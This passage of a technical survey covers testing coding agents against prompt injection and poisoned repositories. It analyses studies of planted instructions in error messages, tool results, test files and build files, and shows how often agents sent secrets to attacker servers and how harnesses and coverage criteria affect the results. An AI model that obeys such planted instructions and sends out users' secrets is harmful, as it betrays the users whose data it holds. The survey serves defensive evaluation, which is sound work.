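The number of runs limits the conclusions that any of these results can support. For every model, the overall compliance rate equals the share of variants with 100% compliance, so no variant succeeded only some of the time. A single response per variant would produce exactly that pattern, and Patel and Pai mention no repeats in the main experiment. If each variant was run only once, "100%" means one success in one run, and the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate extends down to 2.5%.

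The finding on position is weaker than it looks, because position leads error type by only one response from one model. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.1 had already complied with the seed, so moving the instruction to the middle changed the outcome only for GPT-5.5 and Qwen3-Coder. Changing the error type to a compliance block also made those two models comply, and GLM-5.1 was the only model that resisted it.

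Putting the instruction in the middle also required a sentence after it, and the one used promised automatic recovery once the step was complete. The variant therefore changed the instruction's position and also gave the model a new reason to comply. Adding the same sentence to the seed would have been difficult without also putting the instruction between other text, but a neutral closing sentence would have served as a control.

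Two other operators changed the request itself. The more specific version sent the files to a different address. One framing described the files as already sent and gave the model nothing to do, so it is unclear what would count as compliance. Checking that each variant kept the original goal would have caught this.

Patel and Pai also report that putting an attack in an error message triples its success rate, from 16.7% to 50%. The lower figure comes from testing each of the four models with three instructions planted in the results of successful tool calls. Two of those 12 attempts succeeded. The higher figure comes from the seed error message alone, which succeeded with two of the four models. Even if all 16 attempts were independent, Fisher's exact test would give a p-value of 0.24. Both successes without an error message came from Qwen3-Coder, which did not comply with the seed, so that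 model complied more often without an error message. The published example of an instruction in a successful result also asks for different data and gives a different reason than the seed, so the carrier is not the only difference between the two conditions.

A smaller follow-up better supports the idea of implicit authority. Patel and Pai ran each of five planted messages three times with the error format and three times without it, keeping the rest of the conversation the same. In its written reasoning, GLM-5.1 treated the instruction as a required step in 53% of the runs with the error format and in none without it. This is evidence about the model's reasoning rather than its actions, and Patel and Pai still call the idea of a distinct "corrective reasoning mode" speculative.

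The four overall rates also come from different tests, because each model had its own family of variants, in which successful variants had more descendants. Patel and Pai list nine first-generation changes that every model received. GLM-5.1 complied with eight of them, Qwen3-Coder with five, GPT-5.5 with four and Gemini 3.1 Pro with three. GLM-5.1 is still the most vulnerable on these nine, but GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two most resistant models, swap places compared with the overall rates.

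### The same messages in two coding tools

Patel and Pai then tried the same messages on two production coding tools, Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5. No attack succeeded. Both tools flagged the instructions as attempts to steal data.

Patel and Pai offer two explanations for the agents' resistance. One is that the harness protected the model, through the repository's instruction files and through rules that flag risky commands for the user's approval. The other is that the attacker's tool was redundant. Both products had built-in code search, so when the planted tool reported an error, the agent ignored it and used the built-in search instead. Patel and Pai suspect that the agents might have been less resistant without that alternative.

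Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment cannot separate them because moving from the bare model to a product changed the prompt, the tools and the approval rules at once. These were changes to the agent, not the attack. A tester could run the same messages against one copy of the agent without the built-in search and another without the instruction files.

The two products also used the two models that had complied least on their own. Patel and Pai did not test GLM-5.1 or Qwen3-Coder in a coding tool, so it is unknown how well a harness would protect a model that complies with two attacks in three. The result does show that a bare model's compliance rate can differ greatly from that of a coding agent built on it.

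### Changing the meaning or the characters

Ren, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *DeepSeek Robustness Against Semantic-Character Dual-Space Mutated Prompt Injection*, directly compared two kinds of operators. Semantic operators change the wording and framing by replacing words with synonyms, rearranging the text or surrounding it with an invented context. Character-level operators change spelling, spacing or encoding. A third mode uses both. Ren and colleagues sent the results straight to a DeepSeek model as prompts, without an agent or carrier.

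They tested each mode at two temperatures, which control how random the model's output is, and with two limits on answer length. The figures are the share of prompts that succeeded, averaged over search budgets of 25 to 200 prompts.

| Setting | Semantic | Character-level | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low temperature, short answers | .152 | .248 | .242 |
| Low temperature, long answers | .181 | .177 | .202 |
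| High temperature, short answers | .171 | .141 | .166 |
| High temperature, long answers | .167 | .151 | .145 |
| Mean | .168 | .179 | .189 |

Ren and colleagues describe the combined mode as the strongest overall, with a success rate 12.5% (about two percentage points) above the semantic mode and 5.6% (about one point) above the character-level mode. But the combined mode beats both others in only one of the four settings. Without the first row, the semantic mode would be narrowly ahead, at .173, compared with .171 for the combined mode and .156 for the character-level mode. The ranking depends too much on the settings to guide the choice of operators.

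A prompt counted as successful if the answer contained no refusal and at least 40 characters of substantive, relevant text. A helpful answer could therefore pass as a successful attack if rewriting had turned the forbidden request into an innocent question. Ren and colleagues themselves suggest that meaning drifts when the semantic search runs for a long time. An operator that often loses the malicious goal might then look more effective than one that preserves it.

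Tests of coding agents can use a stricter criterion for a successful attack, such as whether a particular file reached a particular address. Drift then causes the opposite error, because a variant that no longer asks for the file will fail and the agent will be credited with resisting it.

### Rules and language models as authors of variants

A rule-based operator applies a fixed transformation. *SNARE* (2026), a study of coding agents that do more than their users asked for, has five operators that draw from fixed pools. For example, one operator adds a phrase about time pressure from a pool of five, and another adds a claim of authority from a pool of four. Anyone with the lists can regenerate a variant exactly and see what changed. But those nine phrases cover very little of what an attacker might write, and a developer could tune an agent to recognise all of them.

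A language model can tailor variants to a particular repository and task and make each one different, but the tester has less control over what changes. A model that rewrites a planted instruction may shorten it, make it more polite and drop the address that is checked to decide whether the attack succeeded. Even if the rewrite keeps the attack's goal, the tester cannot attribute a difference in outcome to a single change.

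The closest controlled comparison concerns faults in code. In *Beyond Fixed Fault Models*, De Rosa, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) injected faults into 37 functions of OpenStack, open-source software for running cloud services. They altered the same functions with a rule-based tool, ProFIPy, and with two language models trained on real bugs. The overall results were similar, with ProFIPy's faults causing visible or measurable failures in 19 cases and the models' faults in 18 and 22.

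ProFIPy and the two models caused different kinds of failure. In the 20 of these functions that belonged to the service that runs virtual machines, ProFIPy's faults crashed the service once, while the models' faults crashed it six and five times. ProFIPy's faults caused seven silent failures, in which an operation reports success but leaves something broken, compared with two and four for the models. De Rosa and colleagues attribute this to the size of the changes. ProFIPy's rules usually changed one expression or statement, so the program kept running with a wrong value, while the models often rewrote several statements and stopped the program. The checks on the models' output confirmed that the code was valid but not that it contained only one change.

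The same trade-off is likely for attack variants, although the samples are small and planted sentences differ from lines of code. A broad rewrite can produce effects that no rule-based change would, but those effects are harder to explain.

De Rosa and colleagues propose using a language model to explore possible faults, then having engineers reduce the most useful ones to their essential change and turn them into fixed operators. For poisoned context, a tester could save every variant the model writes, find the smallest edit that still changes the agent's behaviour, and apply that edit to other seeds. If it has the same effect there, the tester has a new operator. If not, the original variant is still a valid test case, but only for the attack it came from.

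## Running a fault-injection campaign on a coding agent

A campaign runs every planned combination of task, agent and context variant and records the outcomes. Choosing the tasks and repositories comes first, because the task largely determines which files the agent opens and which commands it runs. A poisoned test file, for example, needs a task that leads the agent to run the tests. Each task also needs an automatic check of whether the agent completed it, such as the project's test suite.

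### From the clean run to the reset

The tester first runs each task clean, without the poisoned material, to check that the agent can do it. If the agent never manages to start the build, a planted build script will fail for reasons unrelated to security. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a study of faulty tool results in customer-service tasks, injected a fault only if the agent had first solved the clean task. On one set of 30 retail cases, each of the five agents qualified for between 18 and 22. The drawback of this rule is that the agents no longer face the same cases and the hardest ones drop out.

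Clean runs also help check the measurements. If a clean run is scored as a successful attack, the verdict is wrong, and if the agent warns about an untouched repository, the warning is a false alarm. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for command-line agents, used 720 clean runs (40 tasks with each of 18 models) for comparison with its attacked runs.

The next step is to choose the variants and the injection points. Planted text should not overwrite anything the user's task requires. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a case in AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark of attacks on tool-using agents, in which the user asks the agent to pay a bill but the planted instruction has overwritten the bill. No agent could complete that task, however well it resisted the attack.

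Software can catch many such mistakes before the campaign starts. The test harness in Shaw's *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) rejects a scenario if the file meant to hold the attack does not exist, if the attacker's goal requires a tool that the agent lacks, or if the user's task is impossible with the files provided. Shaw wrote the harness after auditing a benchmark in which 39 of the 43 attacks counted as trials had never reached the agent.

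Each run takes place in a container, an isolated environment with its own files and limited network access. The tester puts the repository and some fake credentials inside it. If the attack sends data out, the container also needs a mock server to replace the attacker's. Cutting off the network entirely would be safer, but then the agent could not download packages, and ordinary tasks would fail.

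During the run, the harness records a trace. Shaw's traces contain every tool call with its arguments and result, any call that a defence blocked, and the agent's final answer. A separate record identifies the model and the exact version of the test files. If the tester later finds a mistake in the verdict, they can correct it and rescore the same runs. Some evidence, such as a changed file, exists only in the container, so Nguyen and colleagues run their automatic checks before deleting the container.

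The next run starts from a fresh copy, because a file changed by one attack could affect the outcome of another. Even with a fresh copy, the agent may behave differently from one run to the next. In one study, He and colleagues gave agents false information and recorded whether they saw evidence against it before using it, only afterwards, or never. In 11 of 89 groups of repeated runs, this result varied between repeats of the same case with the same agent. A campaign therefore needs to run at least some of its cases several times.

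### Altering the repository or a tool's reply

The simplest way to inject poisoned material is to edit the repository before the run. The agent then comes across it as it would in a real attack, and planted code runs when the agent builds or tests the project. This works with any agent, including a commercial product whose internals the tester cannot see. However, the agent's actions determine when it reaches the material, and it may never do so.

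Alternatively, the tester can put a program between the agent and its tools to alter a reply before it reaches the model. This suits carriers outside the repository, such as web pages, issues and error messages, and lets the tester choose exactly which call to alter. Tests of planted code still need a poisoned repository, because changing the text of a reply does not make any code run.

Gupta (2025), in *ReliabilityBench*, gives a short algorithm for altering replies. In outline, it replaces each tool call with this function:

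```python
def call_tool(tool, args):
    fault = draw_fault(profile)        # usually None
    if fault is None:
        return tool(args)
    if fault.recoverable:
        return fault.error_message     # the tool does not run
    return fault.modify(tool(args))    # the tool runs, its result changes
```

The profile sets how often each fault occurs. In the medium profile, 17.5% of calls have a fault. Half of these faults are timeouts or rate limits, and the rest are incomplete results, outdated results and results with an unexpected format. A fault is recoverable if retrying the call can succeed.

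Gupta tested two agent designs on 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. ReAct alternates between reasoning and tool calls, and Reflexion also reviews its own failures. The medium profile lowered ReAct's success rate by 7.5 percentage points and Reflexion's by 10. ReAct recovered from 38 of 47 faults (81%) and Reflexion from 35 of 52 (67%), a gap that chance could easily explain. The evidence is thin for Gupta's conclusion that rate limits do the most damage. Out of 80 runs for each type of fault, agents succeeded in 75 with rate limits alone and 77 with a mixture of faults. Rewording the user's requests had a clearer effect, lowering one model's success rate from 96.9% to 88.1%.

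None of these faults is malicious, but the last line of the function can also deliver an attack. The tool runs normally, and the wrapper adds the planted text to its result. A tester would then choose which call to alter in advance rather than at random, so that every agent encounters the attack at the same point.

The wrapper may itself disturb the agent, for instance by slowing down its tools. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) checked for this by running every task without the wrapper, with the wrapper passing all replies through unchanged, and with the wrapper injecting faults. Without faults, the wrapper made no significant difference in any of 18 comparisons. Faults lowered the average task-completion score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, even though 12.2% of the runs meant to have faults received none. A stored random seed determines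 the faults, but reusing it reproduces them only if the agent makes the same calls.

*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) controls the comparison more tightly. Its software records every tool reply during a clean run, then reruns the agent with the recorded replies, changing exactly one. If the agent makes a call that is not in the recording, the real tool answers. Until that happens, the altered reply is the only difference in what the agent receives from its tools. A developer can then add a defence and repeat the run with the same fault.

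AgentCheck has twelve types of fault in three families, with ten scenarios for each type. Mazumder and Lia ran all 120 scenarios on five agents built from four models. The totals in the last column combine the five agents.

| Family | Types of fault | Scenarios passed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tool execution | Timeout; server error; permission denied; renamed field | 184 of 200 (92%) |
| Data quality | Outdated, contradictory, irrelevant or empty result | 95 of 200 (48%) |
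| Security | Instruction planted in a reply or in a tool's description; false claim; request to send data out | 184 of 200 (92%) |

The agents had the most trouble with bad data that arrived without an error message. When asked for India's current population, three of the five presented a figure from the 2011 census as current, although the reply they received included the year. Overall scores ranged from 77 to 105 out of 120, but they are a poor guide to security. The agent with the lowest total, built on Llama 3.3, had the highest security score, 38 out of 40. All five agents passed all ten scenarios with an instruction planted in a reply, so those scenarios can't be used to compare them.

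Mazumder and Lia repeated 36 scenarios, got identical results, and concluded that any difference between two runs must come from the fault. But some randomness seems to remain, because the Llama agent passed five of the ten permission scenarios in the main comparison and only three when they reran the suite as a baseline for testing defences. In the defence test, automatic retries raised the agent's score on timeouts from three to ten, a change too large to dismiss as noise.

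Recorded replies suit tools that only look things up. A coding agent's commands also change files, and replaying the output of an earlier build does not create the files that the build would. For coding agents, running every command in the container and altering only the chosen reply makes more sense, although the other replies will vary somewhat between runs.

### Deciding whether the attack succeeded

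A verdict can be based on an observed effect (such as a secret arriving at a mock server), the agent's tool calls, or another language model's assessment of the trace.

An observed effect is the best evidence of actual harm, but judging runs only by their effects misses attacks that nearly worked. If the agent tries to send a secret to the attacker but mistypes the address, the server receives nothing and the run counts as resistance. *AgentArmor* (2025) criticises AgentDojo for this, because the benchmark counts an attack as successful only if it produces exactly the change the attacker wanted. *Render Before Reading* (2026) adds a more relaxed count that includes harmful calls with wrong or incomplete arguments. Both counts are useful, because a mistyped address prevents harm in one run but the agent may type it correctly in another.

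A verdict based on tool calls can include attempts that failed or that the harness blocked. It has to depend on each call's arguments as well as the tool's name. Shaw scored the same 258 attack runs under two rules. The success rate was 21.7% when any use of the attacker's chosen tool counted, and 1.2% when the call also had to use the attacker's arguments. The looser rule misclassified 53 runs because an agent often needs the same tool for the user's own task.

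An agent can also make a harmful call and refuse the request in the same run. The benchmark ASB counts these runs as successful attacks, and they make up between 5% and 28% of ASB's reported successes, according to *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (2026). ASB is right to count a run if the call caused harm, because the refusal doesn't undo it. The refusal is worth recording as a separate outcome.

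Tool calls are a weak basis for judging attacks that use planted code. A command that runs the tests looks the same whether or not a test file contains something malicious. The tester has to check for the planted code's effects or record what the command does inside the container.

A model acting as judge can interpret free text, so it is useful for deciding whether an agent warned its user, but it is less dependable for deciding whether an attack succeeded. Nguyen and colleagues found an average attack success rate of 19.6% with a judge and 15.4% with automatic checks. Part of the gap may be because the judge looked for any influence of the planted text on the agent's actions or decisions, whereas the checks looked for evidence such as a changed file or a network request.

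A judge may also mistake the presence of a fault for a failure by the agent. He et al. gave a judge a description of each injected fault and asked whether the agent had relied on it. The judge reported reliance in 16 of the 20 faulted runs it scored where human reviewers had found none, but made the same mistake in only 5 of 32 clean runs. If a judge of prompt injection errs in the same way, it will overstate attack success most for agents that read the poisoned text and ignore it.

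Judges are also poor at telling whether an agent completed its task. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested whether they could distinguish false claims of success from true ones on a customer-service benchmark. No combination of judge and prompt scored above 0.65, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On a coding task, the tester can usually check completion more reliably by running the project's tests.

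When some interpretation is unavoidable, the judge can still have a small role. In *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), ordinary code checks the tool calls and extracts the relevant text, such as the emails sent to one recipient. The judge then answers a single yes-or-no question about that text three times, and the majority answer is used. A check that crashes counts as false, so a software error can make a successful attack count as a failed one. When measuring resistance, it would be better to mark the run as invalid.

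### A campaign of 1,920 runs

The benchmark in *Beyond the Payload*, called CIPR for "Coding In Poisoned Repos", shows how the steps fit together for a coding agent. It uses 20 popular GitHub repositories, five each in Python, JavaScript, C and Java. All have a build file, a test suite, and closed bug reports and feature requests that can serve as tasks. The campaign varies four other things:

- **Task:** prepare the environment, run the tests, fix a bug or build a feature.
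- **Prompt style:** a plain request, or the same request in a chatty, terse or error-ridden style.
- **Skills and rules:** none, ordinary skills, or ordinary skills plus security rules, such as a ban on running unverified code.
- **Injection method:** malicious code in the poisoned file itself, or in a separate script that the poisoned file calls.

Together these give 20 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 1,920 runs. The main agent was Codex with GPT-5.4, working without human approval. An attack counted as successful if a mock server in the container received a secret the researchers had put there. GPT-4o read the traces and decided whether the agent had raised an alert. The results below leave out three runs the researchers could not evaluate.

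| Task | Poisoned file | Attack success | Alerts | Task completed | Completed without a successful attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Run the tests | Test file | 45.5% | 9.4% | 68.7% | 34.9% |
| Prepare the environment | Build file | 24.9% | 34.9% | 73.4% | 50.0% |
| Build a feature | Test file | 14.8% | 1.5% | 45.8% | 36.7% |
| Fix a bug | Test file | 8.6% | 1.3% | 48.3% | 44.7% |

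Poisoned test files succeeded about five times as often when the user asked the agent to run the tests as when the user asked for a bug fix. This is easy to explain, since an agent fixing a bug may run few tests or none. The comparison with preparing the environment is harder to interpret because both the task and the poisoned file change. *Beyond the Payload* suggests that agents inspect build files but treat test files as something to run. The alert rates are consistent with that explanation, but also with a simpler one, that malicious code stands out more in a build file. Poisoning the same file in both tasks would help distinguish between these explanations.

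Adding security rules to the agent's ordinary skills raised its alert rate from 10.1% to 14.8%. Attack success fell from 25.5% to 22.3%, which could be chance. *Beyond the Payload* points out that an alert often comes after the malicious code has run. The rules may have helped with one task, preparing the environment, where alerts rose from 31% to 43% and attack success fell from 26% to 19%, but that fall could also be chance.

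Terse prompts lowered attack success from 25.8% to 20.5%. *Beyond the Payload* gives two conflicting explanations. In one, the agent explores the project more thoroughly and finds the planted code. In the other, it does less work and never reaches the code. The second fits the data better, because terse prompts also lowered the alert and completion rates. In one matched pair of runs, the agent made 52 tool calls after the plain prompt and 37 after the terse one. The effect itself is uncertain, because it was the only significant result among three comparisons (p = 0.036). The researchers had also chosen the prompt styles that differed most from the plain prompt in an earlier experiment on part of the same benchmark.

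Two people labelled 192 traces to check the alert judge. They and the judge each found 20 alerts, but the judge missed three of theirs and reported three they had not found. These errors cancel out in the total but could distort the smaller figures. The judge reported false alerts in 3 of the 172 traces where the people found none. That rate, 1.7%, is slightly higher than the alert rates for fixing bugs and building features, so the few alerts in those two tasks could all be the judge's mistakes.

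### Why one number is not enough

As in VATS, attack success, alerts and task completion can vary independently. A user whose agent completes the task and raises no alert has little reason to suspect a leak. When Codex ran the tests, it completed the task in 68.7% of runs, but it completed the task without a successful attack in only 34.9%. In 33.8% of runs, Codex completed the task and the attack stole a secret. These runs make up about three quarters of the successful attacks on that task.

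An agent can also avoid an attack by doing very little. *Render Before Reading* tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on AgentDojo and recorded no successful attacks with the default prompt. In the traces, the model often put off financial actions when the request lacked details. The researchers switched to a prompt that told the model to go ahead without asking for clarification, so that a failed attack would be less likely to reflect inaction.

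The same problem affects CIPR's comparison of agents. These figures come from runs without skills or rules.

| Agent | Attack success, all tasks | Attack success, running tests | Alerts | Task completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 23.0% | 41.9% | 12.8% | 29.1% |
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 22.6% | 44.7% | 10.5% | 36.8% |
| OpenCode with GPT-5.4 | 7.7% | 13.1% | 6.0% | 20.6% |
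| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 6.6% | 12.2% | 8.5% | 0.0% |

With the same model, attacks succeeded about three times as often in Codex as in OpenCode, so the harness matters a great deal, though OpenCode also completed fewer tasks. *Beyond the Payload* describes Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as the most resistant. But Claude Code completed none of 610 tasks, which is hard to believe because some only involved running tests. Another 53 of its runs ended in infrastructure errors. Either the completion check did not work for Claude Code or something kept the agent from working. Until the reason is known, Claude Code's low attack success rate is weak evidence of resistance.

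The completion figures for Codex also need caution, because *Beyond the Payload* gives two completion rates, 36.8% and 64.3%, for the same runs with GPT-5.4 and no skills or rules. If the lower figure is correct, the agent finished its task in fewer of the successful attacks. The benchmark also reports no clean runs, which would have shown how often each agent completes these tasks without an attack and how often it raises false alarms.

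CIPR covers many situations but runs each one only once. Each combination of task, prompt style and skill setting has 40 runs, one for each pairing of 20 repositories with two injection methods. The researchers chose breadth over repetition because running agents in containers is expensive. Their averages therefore reflect a range of projects, but the published confidence intervals treat runs on the same repository as independent. Repeating a random sample of the cases, say ten times each, would show how much outcomes vary from run to run and would take far fewer runs than repeating every case.

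## Coverage criteria: when has enough been tested?

A campaign can include thousands of runs and still leave out the situation in which an agent is weakest. CIPR's 1,920 runs poisoned only test files and build files, so they don't measure resistance to attacks in a README or a bug report. A coverage criterion exposes such gaps by listing what a test set must exercise, so that testers can measure the share it has exercised.

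For ordinary programs, the list usually comes from the source code. Branch coverage, for example, is the share of a program's decision outcomes that at least one test has produced. Applied to an agent, it measures the harness, whose central loop can be as short as this:

```python
while True:
    action = model(context)
    if action.kind == "finish":
        break
    if risky(action) and not approved(action):
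        context += "The user refused this command."
    else:
        context += run(action)
```

Suppose the model reads a harmless source file, proposes a risky command that the user refuses, and then finishes. That run produces both outcomes of both `if` statements, so branch coverage is 100%. If the model had opened a poisoned README instead, the harness would have executed the same lines, because the file name is only a value inside `action`.

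*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) points out that code coverage also misses which tools an agent selects, how it delegates work and what it changes in its environment. The paper finds no widely accepted standard to replace code coverage. Developers rely on judgments specific to each project, such as sampling recorded runs or setting an acceptable failure rate. Researchers have proposed several more formal criteria, which differ mainly in where the list of things to test comes from.

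### Tools, paths and states

Bhardwaj's AgentAssay, the framework that also supplied operators for agent mutants, builds its list from the agent's recorded behaviour. The list has five parts, each scored between 0 and 1.

| Part | What the score measures |
| --- | --- |
| Tools | Share of the available tools that the agent called at least once |
| Paths | Distinct sequences of actions and tools, divided by an estimate of how many exist |
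| States | Number of distinct situations the agent reached, converted to a score |
| Boundaries | Share of extreme parameter values, such as an empty list, that a run passed to a tool |
| Models | Share of the supported models that the tester tried |

Tool coverage is easy to compute but crude because, as Bhardwaj notes, one trivial call counts as much as varied use. This is a serious limitation for coding agents, which often have a shell tool that can read any file and run any program. Listing the contents of a folder is enough to cover the shell tool.

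Path coverage has the same limitation as branch coverage. Bhardwaj defines a path as a sequence of action types and tools, without the arguments. An agent that opens a poisoned README therefore follows the same path as one that opens a clean source file with the same tool. A tester could add the carrier to each step, but the number of paths would grow quickly.

That number is already unknown, so Bhardwaj estimates it with Chao1, a formula that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have not yet seen:

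**estimated paths = d + f₁² / (2f₂)**

d is the number of distinct paths observed, f₁ the number seen exactly once and f₂ the number seen exactly twice. With 10 distinct paths, six seen once and two seen twice, the estimated total is 10 + 36/4 = 19 paths and coverage is 53%. If the next run follows a new path, the estimate rises to 11 + 49/4 = 23.25 and coverage drops to 47%, even though the tester has observed one more path. Bhardwaj acknowledges these drops and shows that they fade as the test set grows.

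The state coverage score is 1 − e^(−n/λ), where n is the number of distinct states observed and λ is the number the tester expects. An agent that reached 50 states scores 63% if λ is 50 but 39% if λ is 100. Choosing λ requires some testing first, which Bhardwaj calls a chicken-and-egg problem. Scores from two projects are comparable only if both used the same λ and grouped states the same way.

The overall score is the geometric mean of the five parts, the fifth root of their product. Bhardwaj chose it because a zero in any part makes the total zero. A low score above zero has less effect, so a tester who tried only one of four supported models would still get 76% if the other parts were perfect.

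Bhardwaj expects test sets with higher coverage to find more faults and refers to the experiments for confirmation. But the published results give token counts, costs and response times, with no coverage scores.

### Permissions, restrictions and handoffs

Instead of estimating what an agent might do, a tester can start from what its developers have declared. Kahani and Bagherzadeh did this for the ten multi-agent systems that they later mutated. They read each system's specification as a graph and took four lists from it: the agents a request can reach, the tools each agent may use, the tools it must not use, and the handoffs between agents. Each list has its own coverage score. For a list O and a set of tests X,

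**coverage = |{ω ∈ O : some test x in X exercises ω}| / |O|**

An empty list counts as fully covered. The airline system has three agents, two permissions, four restrictions and four handoffs, so its tests have 13 items to cover.

A language model had up to five attempts to write a user request that exercised each permission or handoff, and was shown what the system had done after each attempt. The requests exercised 45 of 65 permissions (69%) and 31 of 41 handoffs (76%). Most misses involved agents several handoffs away from the start, or agents with overlapping roles.

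Restrictions need a stricter rule, because an agent that never calls a forbidden tool may have had no reason to call it. Kahani and Bagherzadeh therefore count a restriction as exercised only if the record includes an event at that boundary, such as a blocked call, a refusal or an attempted call.

The experiment counted only attempted calls. Requests designed to tempt an agent towards a forbidden tool produced attempts for 23 of 248 restrictions, or 9%. For each of the other 225, the agent may have respected the restriction under pressure, or no request may have tested it. In the airline system, for instance, requests to change a seat tended to go to the agent allowed to change seats. Such a request does not test whether the question-answering agent would have refused.

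The count of 23 is also slightly too low. It includes none of the airline system's four restrictions, even though that system's routing agent tried to use a forbidden tool in one run. The attempt didn't count because the request was aimed at a different agent. The 9% also depends heavily on one investment system, which has 132 of the restrictions but only six of the violations. Without it, the rate is 17 of 116, or 15%. All these figures come from single runs with gpt-4.1-mini.

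The rule for restrictions suits poisoned context well. An attack that asks an agent to email a private file tests the ban on emailing private files only if the agent reads the request and then either tries to send the file or refuses. The graph is less useful for a typical coding agent, because a single permission to use the shell covers most of what an attacker would want to do.

### Harness decisions and written rules

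Code coverage is more informative when measured only on the parts of the harness that respond to the model. Xiong and colleagues traced each model reply through the code of the ten open-source agents they studied and marked every statement that uses a value derived from the reply or runs because of such a value. On average, the marked code made up 22% of the lines and 32% of the branches. The developers' tests covered 44% of those lines and 41% of those branches.

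Xiong and colleagues also examined 700 decisions in this code. The tests had produced every outcome for 26% of them, some outcomes for 25% and none for 50%. Checks that enforce a policy had the highest coverage, with 15 of 30 fully covered, compared with 14 of 98 decisions about coordinating the agent's work. Much poisoned context arrives as feedback from the agent's environment, and 55% of the decisions that process this feedback had no test.

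A test can run a line without detecting a fault in it. About 26% of the mutants in the same study survived even though a test had executed the changed code. Extra coverage can still be useful. Xiong and colleagues built a test generator that raised line coverage of this code by an average of 26 percentage points within two hours. It helped them find 88 previously unknown bugs in recent releases. One left a secret unmasked in the saved history of Browser Use, an agent that operates a web browser.

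Tests of this kind usually replace the model with scripted replies. They can show that an approval check works when the model proposes a dangerous command, but not whether a planted sentence would lead the model to propose it.

Part of an agent's intended behaviour is written in prose rather than code. *Skill Coverage* (Tan, Huang and Sun, 2026) turned the instructions in 202 skills into 4,283 rules of the form "When [condition], the agent shall [behaviour]". A run covers a rule if the rule's condition arises, whether or not the agent obeys it. For example, one rule requires the agent to use formulas when it adds calculated values to a spreadsheet. A run in which the agent adds no calculated values does not cover that rule.

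Tan and colleagues applied this to 87 tasks from SkillsBench, a benchmark of whether skills help agents, using five combinations of agent and model. The average run covered 39% to 46% of the rules in the skills supplied for its task, and even successful runs averaged only 50% to 61%. Test coverage is usually measured across all runs together, counting a rule as covered once any run has exercised it. By that measure, the shares would be the same or higher.

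A language model decided which rules each run had covered. It agreed with human reviewers in 89% of a sample of 359 cases, while two humans agreed with each other in 98%. The model is accurate enough to show that large parts of the skills went untested, but not to rank the five combinations, which were within seven points of each other.

For security, the condition that triggers a rule matters as much as the rule itself. CIPR's ban on running unverified code is covered only when an agent has unverified code to run. The criterion also depends on the skill being trustworthy, because an agent that obeys every rule in an attacker's skill carries out the attack.

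### Directions inside the model

With access to a model's internal activity, a tester can measure coverage there instead. Older criteria for neural networks count how many neurons a test set activates, but much of a language model's activity has nothing to do with safety. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, first narrow it down. They run 100 harmful prompts through the model, record its activity in several middle layers, and use principal component analysis to find the 64 directions along which this activity varies most. For a new prompt x, the strength of direction j is

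**fⱼ(x) = vⱼ · (h(x) − μ)**

where h(x) is the model's activity, μ the average over the 100 prompts and vⱼ the direction. The simplest of six criteria is the share of directions that at least one test prompt activates beyond a threshold. Another counts pairs of directions that a single prompt activates together, out of 2,016 possible pairs.

Wei and colleagues compared these criteria with five neuron-based ones by adding different kinds of prompts to a test set. On the SorryBench benchmark, adding harmless prompts raised the neuron-based scores by an average of 21.6% but the new scores by only 0.8%. This is an advantage because harmless prompts should not make a safety test look more thorough. The new criteria were less consistent at rewarding jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to produce harmful content it should refuse. The score on the simplest criterion rose by 5.0% when the researchers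 added successful jailbreaks and by 5.2% when they added ordinary harmful prompts.

The scores also depend on the thresholds. With Qwen-2.5, the initial prompts already scored 99% on single directions and 100% on pairs, which left almost no room for improvement. Wei and colleagues also offer a version that sets the thresholds from the 100 initial prompts.

Most of the evidence comes from seven-billion-parameter models given harmful requests directly, without tools or files. A planted instruction such as "run the setup script first" looks harmless, so directions learned from openly harmful requests may not capture it. A tester would need to find new directions from planted instructions. Even then, an uncovered direction would be hard to turn into a new test, because principal component analysis does not identify what each direction represents. Outside testers cannot use the method on commercial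 models whose internals they cannot access.

### Attacks that known defences do not stop

How similar two attacks look doesn't reliably show whether they exploit the same weakness. SafeAudit, the tool from *Who Tests the Testers?* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026), instead treats a case as new if protections derived from an existing benchmark fail to prevent the harm.

SafeAudit first has a language model read each benchmark case and write a "MUST" or "MUST NOT" rule that would have prevented the unsafe action. An algorithm selects a small set of rules that together handle all the cases, and people remove duplicates. Separately, SafeAudit generates new cases by listing plausible chains of tool calls, working out how each could go wrong and writing matching user requests. It then adds the rules to the agent's prompt one by one, rerunning the cases that are still unsafe after each addition and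 dropping those that become safe.

**uncovered rate = cases still unsafe after the last rule / all generated cases**

Chen and colleagues report that more than 20% of unsafe behaviour was still not covered across three benchmarks and twelve environments. A successful case is therefore more than a rewording of something the benchmark's rules already handle. None of the other criteria can guarantee this.

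The rate can be wrong in either direction. A case may remain unsafe only because the model ignored a rule that plainly applied, in which case it shouldn't count as new. This is a real possibility with the agents in the main comparison, which used GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B, all older small models. Setting aside part of the benchmark and deriving rules from the rest would show how often this happens. In the other direction, a case can drop out by luck. If the agent acts unsafely in 90% of runs and no rule affects it, the case has only a 35% chance of still being in the pool after ten rules with one run each.

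SafeAudit also mostly concerns accidents. Its users have harmless or unclear intentions, and in the typical failure an agent transfers money using an outdated account number. The 20% is therefore not an estimate of how many prompt injections existing benchmarks miss.

A tester could adapt the method to attacks fairly directly. They would strengthen an agent until it withstood a public list of attacks, then count a context variant as new only if it still succeeded against that agent. The result would depend on which defences the tester chose, and if the agent failed to use them properly, the tester would count old attacks as new.

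### Pairs and triples of operator values

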